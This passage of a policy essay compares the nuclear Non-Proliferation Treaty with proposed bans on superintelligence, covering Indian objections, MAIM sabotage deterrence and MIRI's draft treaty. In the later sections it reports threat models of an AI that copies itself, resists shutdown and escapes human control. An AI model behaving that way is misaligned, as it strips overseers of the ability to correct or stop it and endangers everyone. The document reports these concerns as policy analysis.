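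American efforts continued after a state had succeeded. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, covered in the same review forum, found that the United States made arrangements with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan under which each agreed not to test a device or declare that it had one. These arrangements kept the published rule intact but gave three friendly states an unwritten exemption. Rabinowitz and Miller count such deals as non-proliferation policy, while Nuti thinks they show that the United States had higher priorities.

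Gavin argues that American leaders pursued inhibition chiefly to remain free to act as they pleased around the world, since even a small nuclear arsenal in another country would limit them. He doesn't think fear of attack was the main reason, because a government that used a nuclear weapon against the United States would be committing suicide. He quotes a senior official in the second Bush administration who said, "My ideal number of nuclear-weapons states is one."

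According to Gavin, this freedom required burdensome security commitments, sacrificed interests and even war. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up the bomb, and it stationed forces abroad to make the promise believable. An AI ban on this pattern would need similar guarantees. A country that renounced frontier training runs would ask who would protect it from a neighbour that broke the rules, and it might reasonably want that protection to include the exempt developer's own systems.

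Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA who also took part in the forum, warns against overstating the consistency of American policy. Officials in the Johnson administration, which negotiated the treaty, claimed that every administration since 1945 had worked to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. They left out Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme of nuclear assistance, which many scholars think helped the technology to spread.

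### Superpowers and superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies nuclear strategy to AI most directly. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. As Hatz outlines the strategy, the United States would deter rivals from seeking dominance through superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and strengthen its own competitiveness.

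The non-proliferation part covers chips, model weights and misuse. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers from diverting them. Developers would guard the weights of their most capable models, since anyone who stole them could use the model without having to train it. They would also build in technical safeguards to prevent customers from using a model to make, for instance, a biological weapon. These measures are aimed chiefly at terrorists and rogue states. The United States and China could cooperate on them without being on good terms, because neither gains from a terrorist group having a dangerous model.

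Secrecy may be the weakest of these measures. Hatz describes a 2022 study by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord of how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the programme's main laboratory, an AI project's key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence to restrain the great powers themselves. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project, perhaps by covertly degrading training runs or, at the extreme, by physically damaging data centres. Since each side could expect this, neither would make a bid for dominance. Unlike the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, the powers with the best hackers and missiles would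 hold one another back. Weaker states would have neither superintelligence nor the means to stop others from building it.

It is uncertain whether the threat would work. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This is nearly the opposite arrangement. If China believed that the United States would answer sabotage with force, it might let an American project go ahead.

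According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why the 1968 treaty succeeded when the 1946 Baruch Plan had failed. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, but by the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both saw a benefit in keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small. Nuti's explanation is similar. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and what they would gain from collective restraint.

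Both governments could easily see that they were vulnerable to nuclear weapons, because they had watched the tests and could count the missiles. With superintelligence, each power would have to accept that it was in danger from a system that does not exist yet, and experts disagree about the danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main source of risk, because it makes miscalculation more likely. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that competition is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war.

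James Fearon, a third contributor, argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, an American superintelligence would not let the United States disarm China, so the Chinese government would have less reason to panic and both governments would have less reason to race. They would also lose the fear that might push them into a treaty. But Fearon thinks AGI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people and weaken social cohesion. Those dangers come from the technology spreading to third parties and threaten the United States and China in much the same way, which gives the two countries a shared interest like the one Boudreaux and colleagues find behind the 1968 treaty.

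### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Axios reported that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for communication about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange is due by November.

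In December 2025 the US State Department also launched Pax Silica, a coalition that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Its members include Japan and South Korea but not China.

None of these arrangements limits AI development in either country, so a government could honour all of them and still start the largest training run in history. The table compares them with the superpowers' conduct over the nuclear treaty.

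| Step | The United States and the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons | The United States and China, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the danger of a crisis | A hotline in 1963 | An incident channel, announced in September 2026 |
| Agree on a limit | A joint text that became the 1968 treaty | A dialogue, with no agreed limit |
| Bring allies into line | Each pressed its own side to sign | The United States recruits partners for a coalition without China |
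| Withhold the technology from third parties | Neither helped the other's defectors to build a bomb, with some exceptions | No joint rule |

The first row gives some reason for hope, because the hotline also limited no weapons and the treaty followed only five years later. But the hotline came after the frightening Cuban missile crisis, from which both governments drew the same lesson.

The third row weakens the comparison. The Soviet Union badly wanted West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons, as the United States was pressing it to do, whereas gathering chip-making allies into Pax Silica strengthens the United States against China. The coalition could later help enforce a joint ban, because its members control much of the chip supply, but for now it serves US competition with China.

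American policy on third parties has also become looser. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries could not buy them. This was a kind of unequal regime, imposed by one country through its export licences. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, says the United States is now publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race. China's premier, Li Qiang, responded in July with his own governance plan and a proposal for a new world organisation.

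In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this looks more like the 1950s than the 1960s. Each power still sees more to gain from supplying its friends than from denying the technology to everyone, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download. It is hard to think of an ally that has used advanced AI to defy either power, the way France and China used the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. That warning is fair for present policy, but it is a weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence alone, which no sector's regulator could enforce.

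### If the powers fall out

A ban that depends on agreement between rivals may collapse when they stop agreeing. Macdonald raised this problem with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which models two superpowers, because the world no longer has the same two. She asked what would happen if the United States became unwilling or unable to enforce the regime, and whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in colluding.

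Later work suggests that the worry was justified. In *The End of Inhibition* (2023), Anderson, Bell and Tretter credit American policy with helping to keep proliferation slow since 1945, but argue that the policy is losing its effect. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, finds that nuclear cooperation among the United States, Russia and China has broken down in recent years. It blames competition among the three powers and what it calls perverse alliance arrangements with new proliferators. Russia, for example, voted in the Security Council for sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme, but in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, and in June it signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea.

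Defenders of the second view can reply that the nuclear ban has outlived the agreement that created it. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, yet the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Gavin notes that American alliances and security guarantees often expanded after the Cold War, although the Soviet threat had gone. By then the regime had inspectors and near-universal membership, and many governments had built their security around it. North Korea's bomb did not lead South Korea or Japan to build one. The Quincy Institute adds that cooperation remains in the strategic interest of all three powers and that they could revive it. An equal ban would also depend on the strongest states, because no treaty, however fair, could bind the United States or China if they were determined to break it.

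I find the reply convincing for nuclear weapons and weaker for AI.

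## Third view: an unequal ban is unjust and will be resisted

Even if the United States and China agreed on an unequal ban, other governments would have to decide whether to obey a rule they had not written. India made the fullest case against accepting such a rule in the 1960s, when it opposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has never joined. Its diplomats objected to the draft clause by clause while it could still be changed. Confidential papers from the period are now public, so historians can compare what India said in Geneva with what its officials told their prime minister.

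### India's objections to the draft

In March 1967, India's foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, told parliament that the treaty should not be discriminatory or unequal, and should not hold back nuclear science in developing countries (Parliament of India, 1967). That August, the American and Soviet governments presented their joint draft to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty in Geneva.

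India's representative, V. C. Trivedi, replied on 28 September (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). He argued that new nuclear powers appear because the old ones keep building weapons. British and French delegates had once given the same warning, and France and China had since tested bombs. Trivedi therefore wanted a treaty to stop both the growth of existing arsenals, which diplomats call vertical proliferation, and the spread of weapons to more states. The draft forbade only the spread. It addressed disarmament with good intentions in the preamble, and Trivedi saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".

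His amendments were milder than his language. He wanted Article II to commit every party to stop manufacturing nuclear weapons, which would have left existing stocks in place, and he admitted that the threat from those stocks would remain. He would have liked the treaty to include a disarmament programme, but he knew that the nuclear powers would refuse, so he asked for an article in which they resolved to take meaningful steps towards disarmament. India was thus willing to tolerate very unequal arsenals, as long as the same rule on future production applied to every state.

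The equivalent for AI would be a halt to all frontier training runs, including those of the leading companies, with each developer keeping its existing models. On Trivedi's reasoning, exempting a developer would be unacceptable because it would allow that developer to keep building new models.

He applied the same test to inspections. He wanted them to concentrate on plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, since mines and reactors are no military danger by themselves. He also wanted them to cover such plants in every country, because he saw no reason to suspect only "the weak, the unarmed and the unpossessed". He said the drafters could fix the article on inspections just by deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon States". The five would then decide how strict the system was by deciding what they would accept for themselves.

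Trivedi also rejected the inducements on which the first two views rely. He argued that a guarantee of protection was not security, because the danger came from arsenals that the treaty would allow to grow. At an earlier session of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, he had said, "Nobody wants any compensation." India wanted all countries to stop producing material for bombs. A government that thought this way about superintelligence would regard a share of the exempt developer's profits as irrelevant.

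Romania, a member of the Soviet alliance, also objected. Its delegate, Ecobesco, told the same meeting that without steps towards disarmament the treaty would "legalize the division of the world" into two kinds of state. Romania signed the treaty the following year.

### What the officials wrote in private

In April 1968, M. A. Husain, a senior Indian diplomat, sent Prime Minister Indira Gandhi a top-secret note titled *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain 1968). It listed India's four public objections to the treaty, which were that it did not stop nuclear-armed states from enlarging their arsenals, had no purposeful link with disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on states without the weapons. Husain then assessed how well each objection would stand up.

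Husain called the complaint about growing arsenals "purely tactical" and unconvincing, since most countries understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons. India had also defended a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, but he considered the distinction between peaceful and military explosions scientifically untenable. In his view, pressing for inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states would do little except embarrass the Soviet Union. But he thought India was entitled to demand more urgency on disarmament.

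His tactical advice followed from a decision the government had already taken. He advised that India should propose no amendments, because proposing one would imply that it would sign if the amendment passed. If other countries' improvements gathered support, India could welcome them and say that they did not go far enough. The prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, put this into the delegation's instructions, adding in brackets that it was safe to predict that the proposals would fall short (Haksar 1968, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

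The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), a think tank in New Delhi, published a study of these papers, *NPT@50*. It concludes that idealistic language covered a pursuit of national interest, which included keeping open the option of building a bomb. Weiss (2009), in *India and the NPT*, similarly describes a strategy of developing weapons while criticising the regime as discriminatory.

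The papers only partly support such a cynical reading. Haksar was writing in secret, with no foreign audience to impress, yet he argued from principle at length. He compared the treaty to the peace treaty with Japan, which India had refused to sign because it was unequal, and he called refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty a protest against the arms race. He wrote that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone but that having them was neither necessary nor desirable. He also worried about China, a hostile neighbour that had the bomb and would not be signing. Principle and interest both favoured refusing, so we cannot tell from the documents which would have been enough on its own.

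They do show that better terms would not have brought India in. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to negotiate an excluded state into a superintelligence ban. If the state's real reason for refusing is a rival across the border, it could still refuse to sign after the exempt developer had met each of the state's published objections.

India's resistance was also quiet. Haksar told the delegation not to lead any move to delay the treaty. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968, 95 states voted for it, four voted against, and 21 abstained, including India.

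### Three complaints in one phrase

The phrase "nuclear apartheid" compares the treaty with South Africa's system of racial classes fixed by law. IDSA traces a version of it, "atomic apartheid", to speeches Husain gave in Geneva in 1967 and 1968. He was attacking a plan for the nuclear powers to sell peaceful nuclear explosions to countries they barred from developing the devices. About six weeks after the second speech, he told his prime minister that the science did not support India's position on peaceful explosions.

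Thirty years later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Vajpayee, used the phrase to attack the whole regime. India had tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and Singh defended the tests to American readers in *Foreign Affairs*. His article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), conflates three complaints that need different answers.

One complaint is that the line between the two classes is arbitrary. Singh asked why deterrence should work in the West but fail in India. He pointed out that most of the world, from Vancouver to Vladivostok and on to Japan and Australasia, lived under some power's nuclear protection, and that only Africa and southern Asia did not. Compensation does not answer this complaint, and neither does the comparison with doctors and morphine that Bass used to defend unequal rules. Doctors qualify through training that is open to others, whereas a state qualified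 under the treaty by having tested a bomb before 1967.

The Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui thought the treaty's line between nuclear and non-nuclear states was racial as well as arbitrary. The phrase "nuclear apartheid" is often associated with him, though The Conversation's *Lessons from two pan-African giants on how to achieve genuine nuclear disarmament* attributes it to India. In The Minaret (1998), Mazrui claimed that South Africa's leaders "were persuaded to sign" the treaty as soon as the bomb was in danger of falling "into Black hands". South Africa did give up its weapons as white rule was ending, which fits his explanation, but the timing also fits others, such as the end of the war in Angola and the government's wish to escape isolation.

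According to an article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, Mazrui wanted African countries to stop thinking about a nuclear-free zone for the continent and to reconsider their membership of the treaty. He favoured some proliferation in Africa and the Middle East as a means to disarmament everywhere, because he thought the great powers would abolish nuclear weapons only once they feared them in other hands. But the great powers might not disarm, and more countries would then have nuclear weapons. The same tactic would be worse with superintelligence, because a government that started a dangerous project to frighten the leading developers into a ban could lose control of it.

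A different complaint is that the nuclear-weapon states have not met their obligations. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, told the UN General Assembly in 1995 that the treaty's intended balance of responsibilities "was never honoured". *Negotiating the CTBT*, Ghose's article on the nuclear test ban, opens with this remark. A critic who makes this complaint in effect accepts two classes of state for a time, on condition that the nuclear-weapon states do their part. Nye's conditions and MacAskill's shares were meant to answer it, and better conduct by the nuclear-weapon states could settle it. Singh added that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had permanently legitimised the five arsenals.

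The remaining complaint is about selective enforcement. Singh wrote that China had flagrantly violated the treaty by helping Pakistan towards the bomb and had suffered no penalty. He complained that the Clinton administration was still willing to certify that China was not giving such help. In February of the same year, *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, applied the term "nuclear apartheid" to Washington's sanctions on Pakistan. Within a few months, one writer had accused the United States of being too lenient over Pakistan's programme and another had accused it of singling Pakistan out. In 2008 India itself received an exemption from the rules on nuclear trade, and it has since complained less about special treatment.

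Selective enforcement is likely to be the hardest of these to avoid in an AI ban. In MacAskill's draft, the shareholders would judge whether a non-member was in good standing. If the project found that a company in Brazil had trained a model above the limit, and cut the country off from AI trade, the finding might be correct, but the states making it would also gain from having one fewer competitor. Brazil would want somebody else to judge, and would want to know whether the same judge could inspect the project.

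### A treaty with one rule for everyone

In 2017 a large group of non-nuclear-weapon states tried to replace the unequal norm with an equal one. Baldus, Müller and Wunderlich (2022), in *The global nuclear order and the crisis of the nuclear non-proliferation regime*, attribute the negotiations to frustration over the lack of disarmament and concern about the harm nuclear weapons do to people. On 7 July, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained.

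The treaty forbids every party to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station them on its territory. It has no cut-off date and no category of states that may lawfully possess the weapons. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its arsenal and then join, or it can join first, take its weapons off operational status at once and destroy them within a time limit, which the parties later set at ten years. Two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, and no state has a veto.

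The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021 (van Wyk 2023). By the end of 2025 more than seventy states had joined, among them Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, and over twenty more had signed without ratifying. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have the members of NATO and other countries under American protection, such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. The equal rule therefore binds only states that had no nuclear weapons and, for the most part, no nuclear-armed protector. Van Wyk calls those who defend the old norm from outside the treaty "antipreneurs" and thinks disarmament diplomacy must now include them.

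The absentees include India, which had called for universal, non-discriminatory disarmament for half a century. Jayaprakash (2020), an Indian disarmament campaigner, was shocked that his government had stayed away from disarmament proceedings, and accused it of defending the division between nuclear haves and have-nots.

Joelien Pretorius, a South African political scientist, and Tom Sauer, a Belgian one, go further and want states to drop the Non-Proliferation Treaty in favour of the prohibition treaty, as they proposed in *Is it time to ditch the NPT?* (2019). They blame the older treaty for giving the possessors a legal argument that their weapons are a sovereign right, and for becoming the cornerstone of a "severely hypocritical nuclear order". They developed the case in "Ditch the NPT" (*Survival*, 2021), and in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (2022) they treated withdrawal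 as a political tool for advancing disarmament. A state that left and joined the prohibition treaty would still have renounced the bomb, but it would no longer belong to an agreement that lets five others keep it.

Matthew Harries, a British specialist on nuclear policy, replied to Pretorius and Sauer in the same journal with *Response* (Harries 2021). He granted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is flawed, but thought it reckless to take "a sledgehammer to one of the few remaining foundations" of arms control. He argued that the five nuclear-weapon states would lose some legitimacy if other states left en masse, but would also be released from their only treaty promise to negotiate on disarmament, since they have not joined the treaty that would replace this one. States that left in order to build a bomb could also hide among those that left on principle.

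### Staying in, and wanting to join

Hardly any government has taken this advice. Pretorius (2021), in *Nuclear disarmament*, notes that every African state except South Sudan belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. African governments also made their continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone under the Treaty of Pelindaba, against Mazrui's advice. The states that wrote the prohibition treaty described the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the preamble as the cornerstone of the nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and it did so to build weapons, not because of unkept promises to disarm.

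The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the prediction that states will resist an unequal ban, but most of that resistance has taken the form of protest votes, critical working papers and a rival treaty. Very few governments have refused to be bound. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, and all three built the bomb. Together with North Korea, they are the four nuclear-armed states that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. The world has so far survived this, but holdouts from a superintelligence ban could be more dangerous, because a single determined state with enough chips might build the system that everyone else had renounced. The consent of the five or six states most capable of breaking such a ban would therefore matter more than the consent of 180 governments.

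The other reply to the objectors is that some of them wanted to join the states that have nuclear weapons. Singh follows his case for the tests with a section headed "Join the Club", in which he declares that India is now a nuclear-weapon state and that this is not a status for others to grant. Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* explains the tests partly by "a widespread public thirst for international recognition". A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian denied that India had tested in order to fight nuclear apartheid. He argued that relations with China and other neighbours had improved, and that the tests broke India's own long-held doctrine.

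Singh answered this by pointing out that India was an original party to the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, which exempt nobody. The chemical convention tested India's commitment, because India turned out to have a stockpile, which it finished destroying in 2009. The Indian government has therefore given up weapons under an equal ban, though it refused to renounce nuclear weapons under an unequal one. A government that mainly objects to being left out of the nuclear club can consistently want both to join it and to abolish it.

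An AI ban could win over a government that mainly wants standing by offering it a seat in an international consortium. No seat would satisfy a government that thinks nobody should build superintelligence, so negotiators would have to find out which kind of government they were dealing with. India's papers from 1968 suggest that a government's public speeches would be a poor guide.

### What governments have asked for on AI

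So far, governments have complained more about access to AI than about limits on it. When Premier Li Qiang presented China's governance plan in Shanghai in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a new world body, which was founded in July 2026 as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Li presented it as a way to share technology and skills, especially with developing countries, and to coordinate rules. His proposal did not include a cap on training runs. China is one of the two leading developers, and when its officials object to exclusivity, they have American export controls on chips in mind.

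India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and made wider access to computing power, data and skills one of its main themes. Calls for wider access don't show whether a government supports or opposes a superintelligence ban, equal or unequal. A government can want cheap computing for its hospitals and universities and also want nobody to build a system that might escape human control, just as most parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty want reactors but not bombs.

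They do show where an unequal ban would cause friction. MacAskill's limit would allow almost everything a developing country now wants to do with AI, but his draft reserves frontier chips for members. A government that had broken no rules could therefore make all three complaints in Singh's article.

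## Fourth view: a superintelligence ban should exempt no one

India objected to the nuclear exemption because it gave five states power over the rest. Some critics of a superintelligence exemption think an exempt developer would gain no such power, because it would lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including itself. They want a ban that binds every state, company and international consortium, including the United States and China.

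### The argument from uncontrollability

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent". It cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, and he expects a superintelligence to be able to do all three.

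The usual defence of unequal bans depends on the exempt parties being able to control what they are allowed to have. Nye asked the nuclear-weapon states never to treat their bombs as normal weapons and to rely on them less over time, which makes sense only if their governments decide when the bombs go off. An exempt developer's promises would not protect anyone if the developer could not control the superintelligence it had built.

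Browne also recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. AI researchers have no such calculation, and he says leading ones warn that no means of controlling a superintelligence is in sight. Expert opinion is more divided than this suggests. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task, which is alarming but does not show agreement that control is impossible.

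Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply the argument to international projects on the book's website. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares a joint project to a team of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold together any more than one could alone. It adds that a joint project would still need a ban everywhere else to give its staff enough time. Governments would thus have to negotiate nearly everything an equal ban requires, and would still face the risk that the ban was meant to remove.

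A government could accept this reasoning without believing that disaster is certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each very large training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a system that escapes and kills everyone. If twenty developers make ten runs each, the chance of disaster is about 87 per cent. If one exempt developer makes ten runs, it is about 10 per cent, or about 2 per cent if that developer is careful enough to cut the risk of each run to 0.2 per cent. The exemption is much safer than a race, which is the comparison MacAskill invites other countries to make. But compared with a ban that everyone obeys, it adds a 2 per cent chance of death that the excluded countries did not choose. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether governments could get an equal ban and keep it.

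### Where to set the limit

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a consortium that alone could exceed a limit on computing power. Opponents argue that this exemption is hard to justify wherever the limit is set. If the limit is low enough that exceeding it is safe, governments will want to do so for their own medical or military projects, and nobody can honestly tell them that it is too dangerous. If the limit is high enough that exceeding it might be fatal, letting the consortium do so might be fatal too, since an escaped system would do the same harm whoever built it.

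The dilemma also makes a ban with exemptions harder to argue for. People in any country can accept that nobody may build superintelligence because it could kill us all, but if the ban's advocates exempt themselves, others have reason to ask why.

Hausenloy and colleagues have a partial answer, because their consortium would move to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. Such a proof would address loss of control directly, whereas guards and secrecy protect a model from theft. This works only if someone can produce such proofs. If the consortium did, it could share them, and the remaining reason to exclude others would be the fear that they would be careless or malicious.

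That fear may be reasonable. A careless operator can wreck a reactor that a careful one would run for decades, and if advanced AI is similar, the same limit could be safe for one developer and dangerous for another. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone has the technical ability to handle advanced AI safely. The dilemma is strongest if they are right and weakens as safety methods improve.

### A draft treaty with one class of member

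In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the text of a possible ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition open to all states. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

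MIRI says it modeled the first article of its proposed treaty on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the duties are closer to those that Article II places on states without nuclear weapons. Every party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. The United States and China would, in effect, accept the position of non-nuclear-weapon states.

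MIRI's Article I is also stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, in which the nuclear-weapon states promise only not to help others get the bomb. Parties to MIRI's agreement may not permit work that "materially advances" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. They must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by noting that the nuclear regime survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring weapons, whereas they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

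The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. This gives lawyers something they can measure, as the 1967 cut-off date does in the nuclear treaty.

The limits are based on the number of operations in a training run. The last column of the table shows how long a run would take on sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, under fairly optimistic assumptions.

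| Operations in the run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved techniques only, consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions | More than two years |

Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The upper limit is the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above it.

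Within 120 days, every party would have to place any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, while inspectors checked that nobody used them to train a forbidden model.

A limit on operations becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after six years, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 7 × 10^26 operations today, which is close to MacAskill's limit of 10^27. The draft therefore also bans or controls research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no equivalent, since it protects peaceful nuclear research.

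If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, parties could take what the draft calls protective actions. MIRI's *Summary* lists trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, appeals to the Security Council and, in extreme cases, targeted cyber or military attacks. A state could use force only in an emergency or after trying the alternatives. It would have to explain its actions publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work had stopped. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, does not authorise attacks.

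### Inequalities in an equal text

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's governing Executive Council, and MIRI acknowledges that they may remain the only ones. Every council decision would need both countries' votes. The council would appoint the head of the technical body that runs inspections, and either member could veto that body's decisions, including permission for a medical or self-driving project to exceed the upper limit. Amendments would need the consent of both governments. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the board has 35 members.

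An Indian university wanting to train a model with 10^23 operations would therefore need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, while no Indian inspector would have a say over a similar run in California. The Californian developer would still need the Chinese inspector's approval, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states need nobody's permission to make another warhead. In 1967 India's delegate, Trivedi, asked for a halt to production that bound everyone and left existing stocks alone. This draft comes close to granting that, but it lets two governments choose all the inspectors, which he would surely have questioned.

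Existing chips are the other source of inequality. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its sample and China about 15 per cent. The draft leaves chips where they are, so if the agreement collapsed, those two countries could restart large training runs long before anyone else. Scher and colleagues admit that this leaves little time to stop a state that breaks out. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the benefits of running existing AI.

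The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacement and modest growth. This cap would tend to preserve the existing distribution of chips. Selling chip-making machines, even from one party to another, would need the council's unanimous approval. Military and intelligence data centres could receive less intrusive inspections, which Scher and colleagues concede other states might find unfair.

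States that stayed out would fare much worse. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Non-parties could still rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad, though Scher and colleagues mention that parties could cut this off too. MacAskill's plan would at least give compliant non-members a share of the profits. A party that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and cooperate while the others made sure it kept no means of building superintelligence.

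The draft does let any state join on the same terms as every other state outside the council, and it does not reserve superintelligence for the council's members.

### Miotti in 2023 and 2026

Andrea Miotti co-wrote the 2023 consortium paper and now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Miotti's own draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), names no exempt developer. It would have every state prohibit civilian and military systems above 10^24 operations, along with human-level AI and superintelligence at any scale. But he describes the consortium as a promising proposal, and his treaty would have states negotiate an agency to do research on highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. It is unclear from the text whether the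 agency's researchers could exceed the limit before then.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article for the British broadcaster LBC, Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could overpower governments. He argues that if any country builds it, every country is under threat, including the builder. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for "pacing" AI development, and he replies that slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction. That is too strong, since a slower pace would give safety researchers more time, but it would not stop anyone from eventually building superintelligence.

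Miotti wants the United States, Britain and others to ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with other countries and deter anyone who refuses. The West's control over advanced chips would help these countries verify compliance. He says this means only "a coalition of strong countries" that make sure nobody else builds it, not a global regulator. Like MIRI's draft, the plan applies the same ban to everyone and leaves enforcement to powerful countries. AI for defence, science and industry would continue.

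The 2023 and 2026 positions both hold that uncontrolled development could end in catastrophe, and both would use the chip supply to stop such development. The consortium paper would give an international body a monopoly and a research programme that might lead to more powerful systems. The 2026 article proposes neither, and it does not discuss whether a consortium could ever be acceptable. A government could adopt both positions without contradiction by having a consortium work on systems well short of superintelligence, but the article does not propose this.

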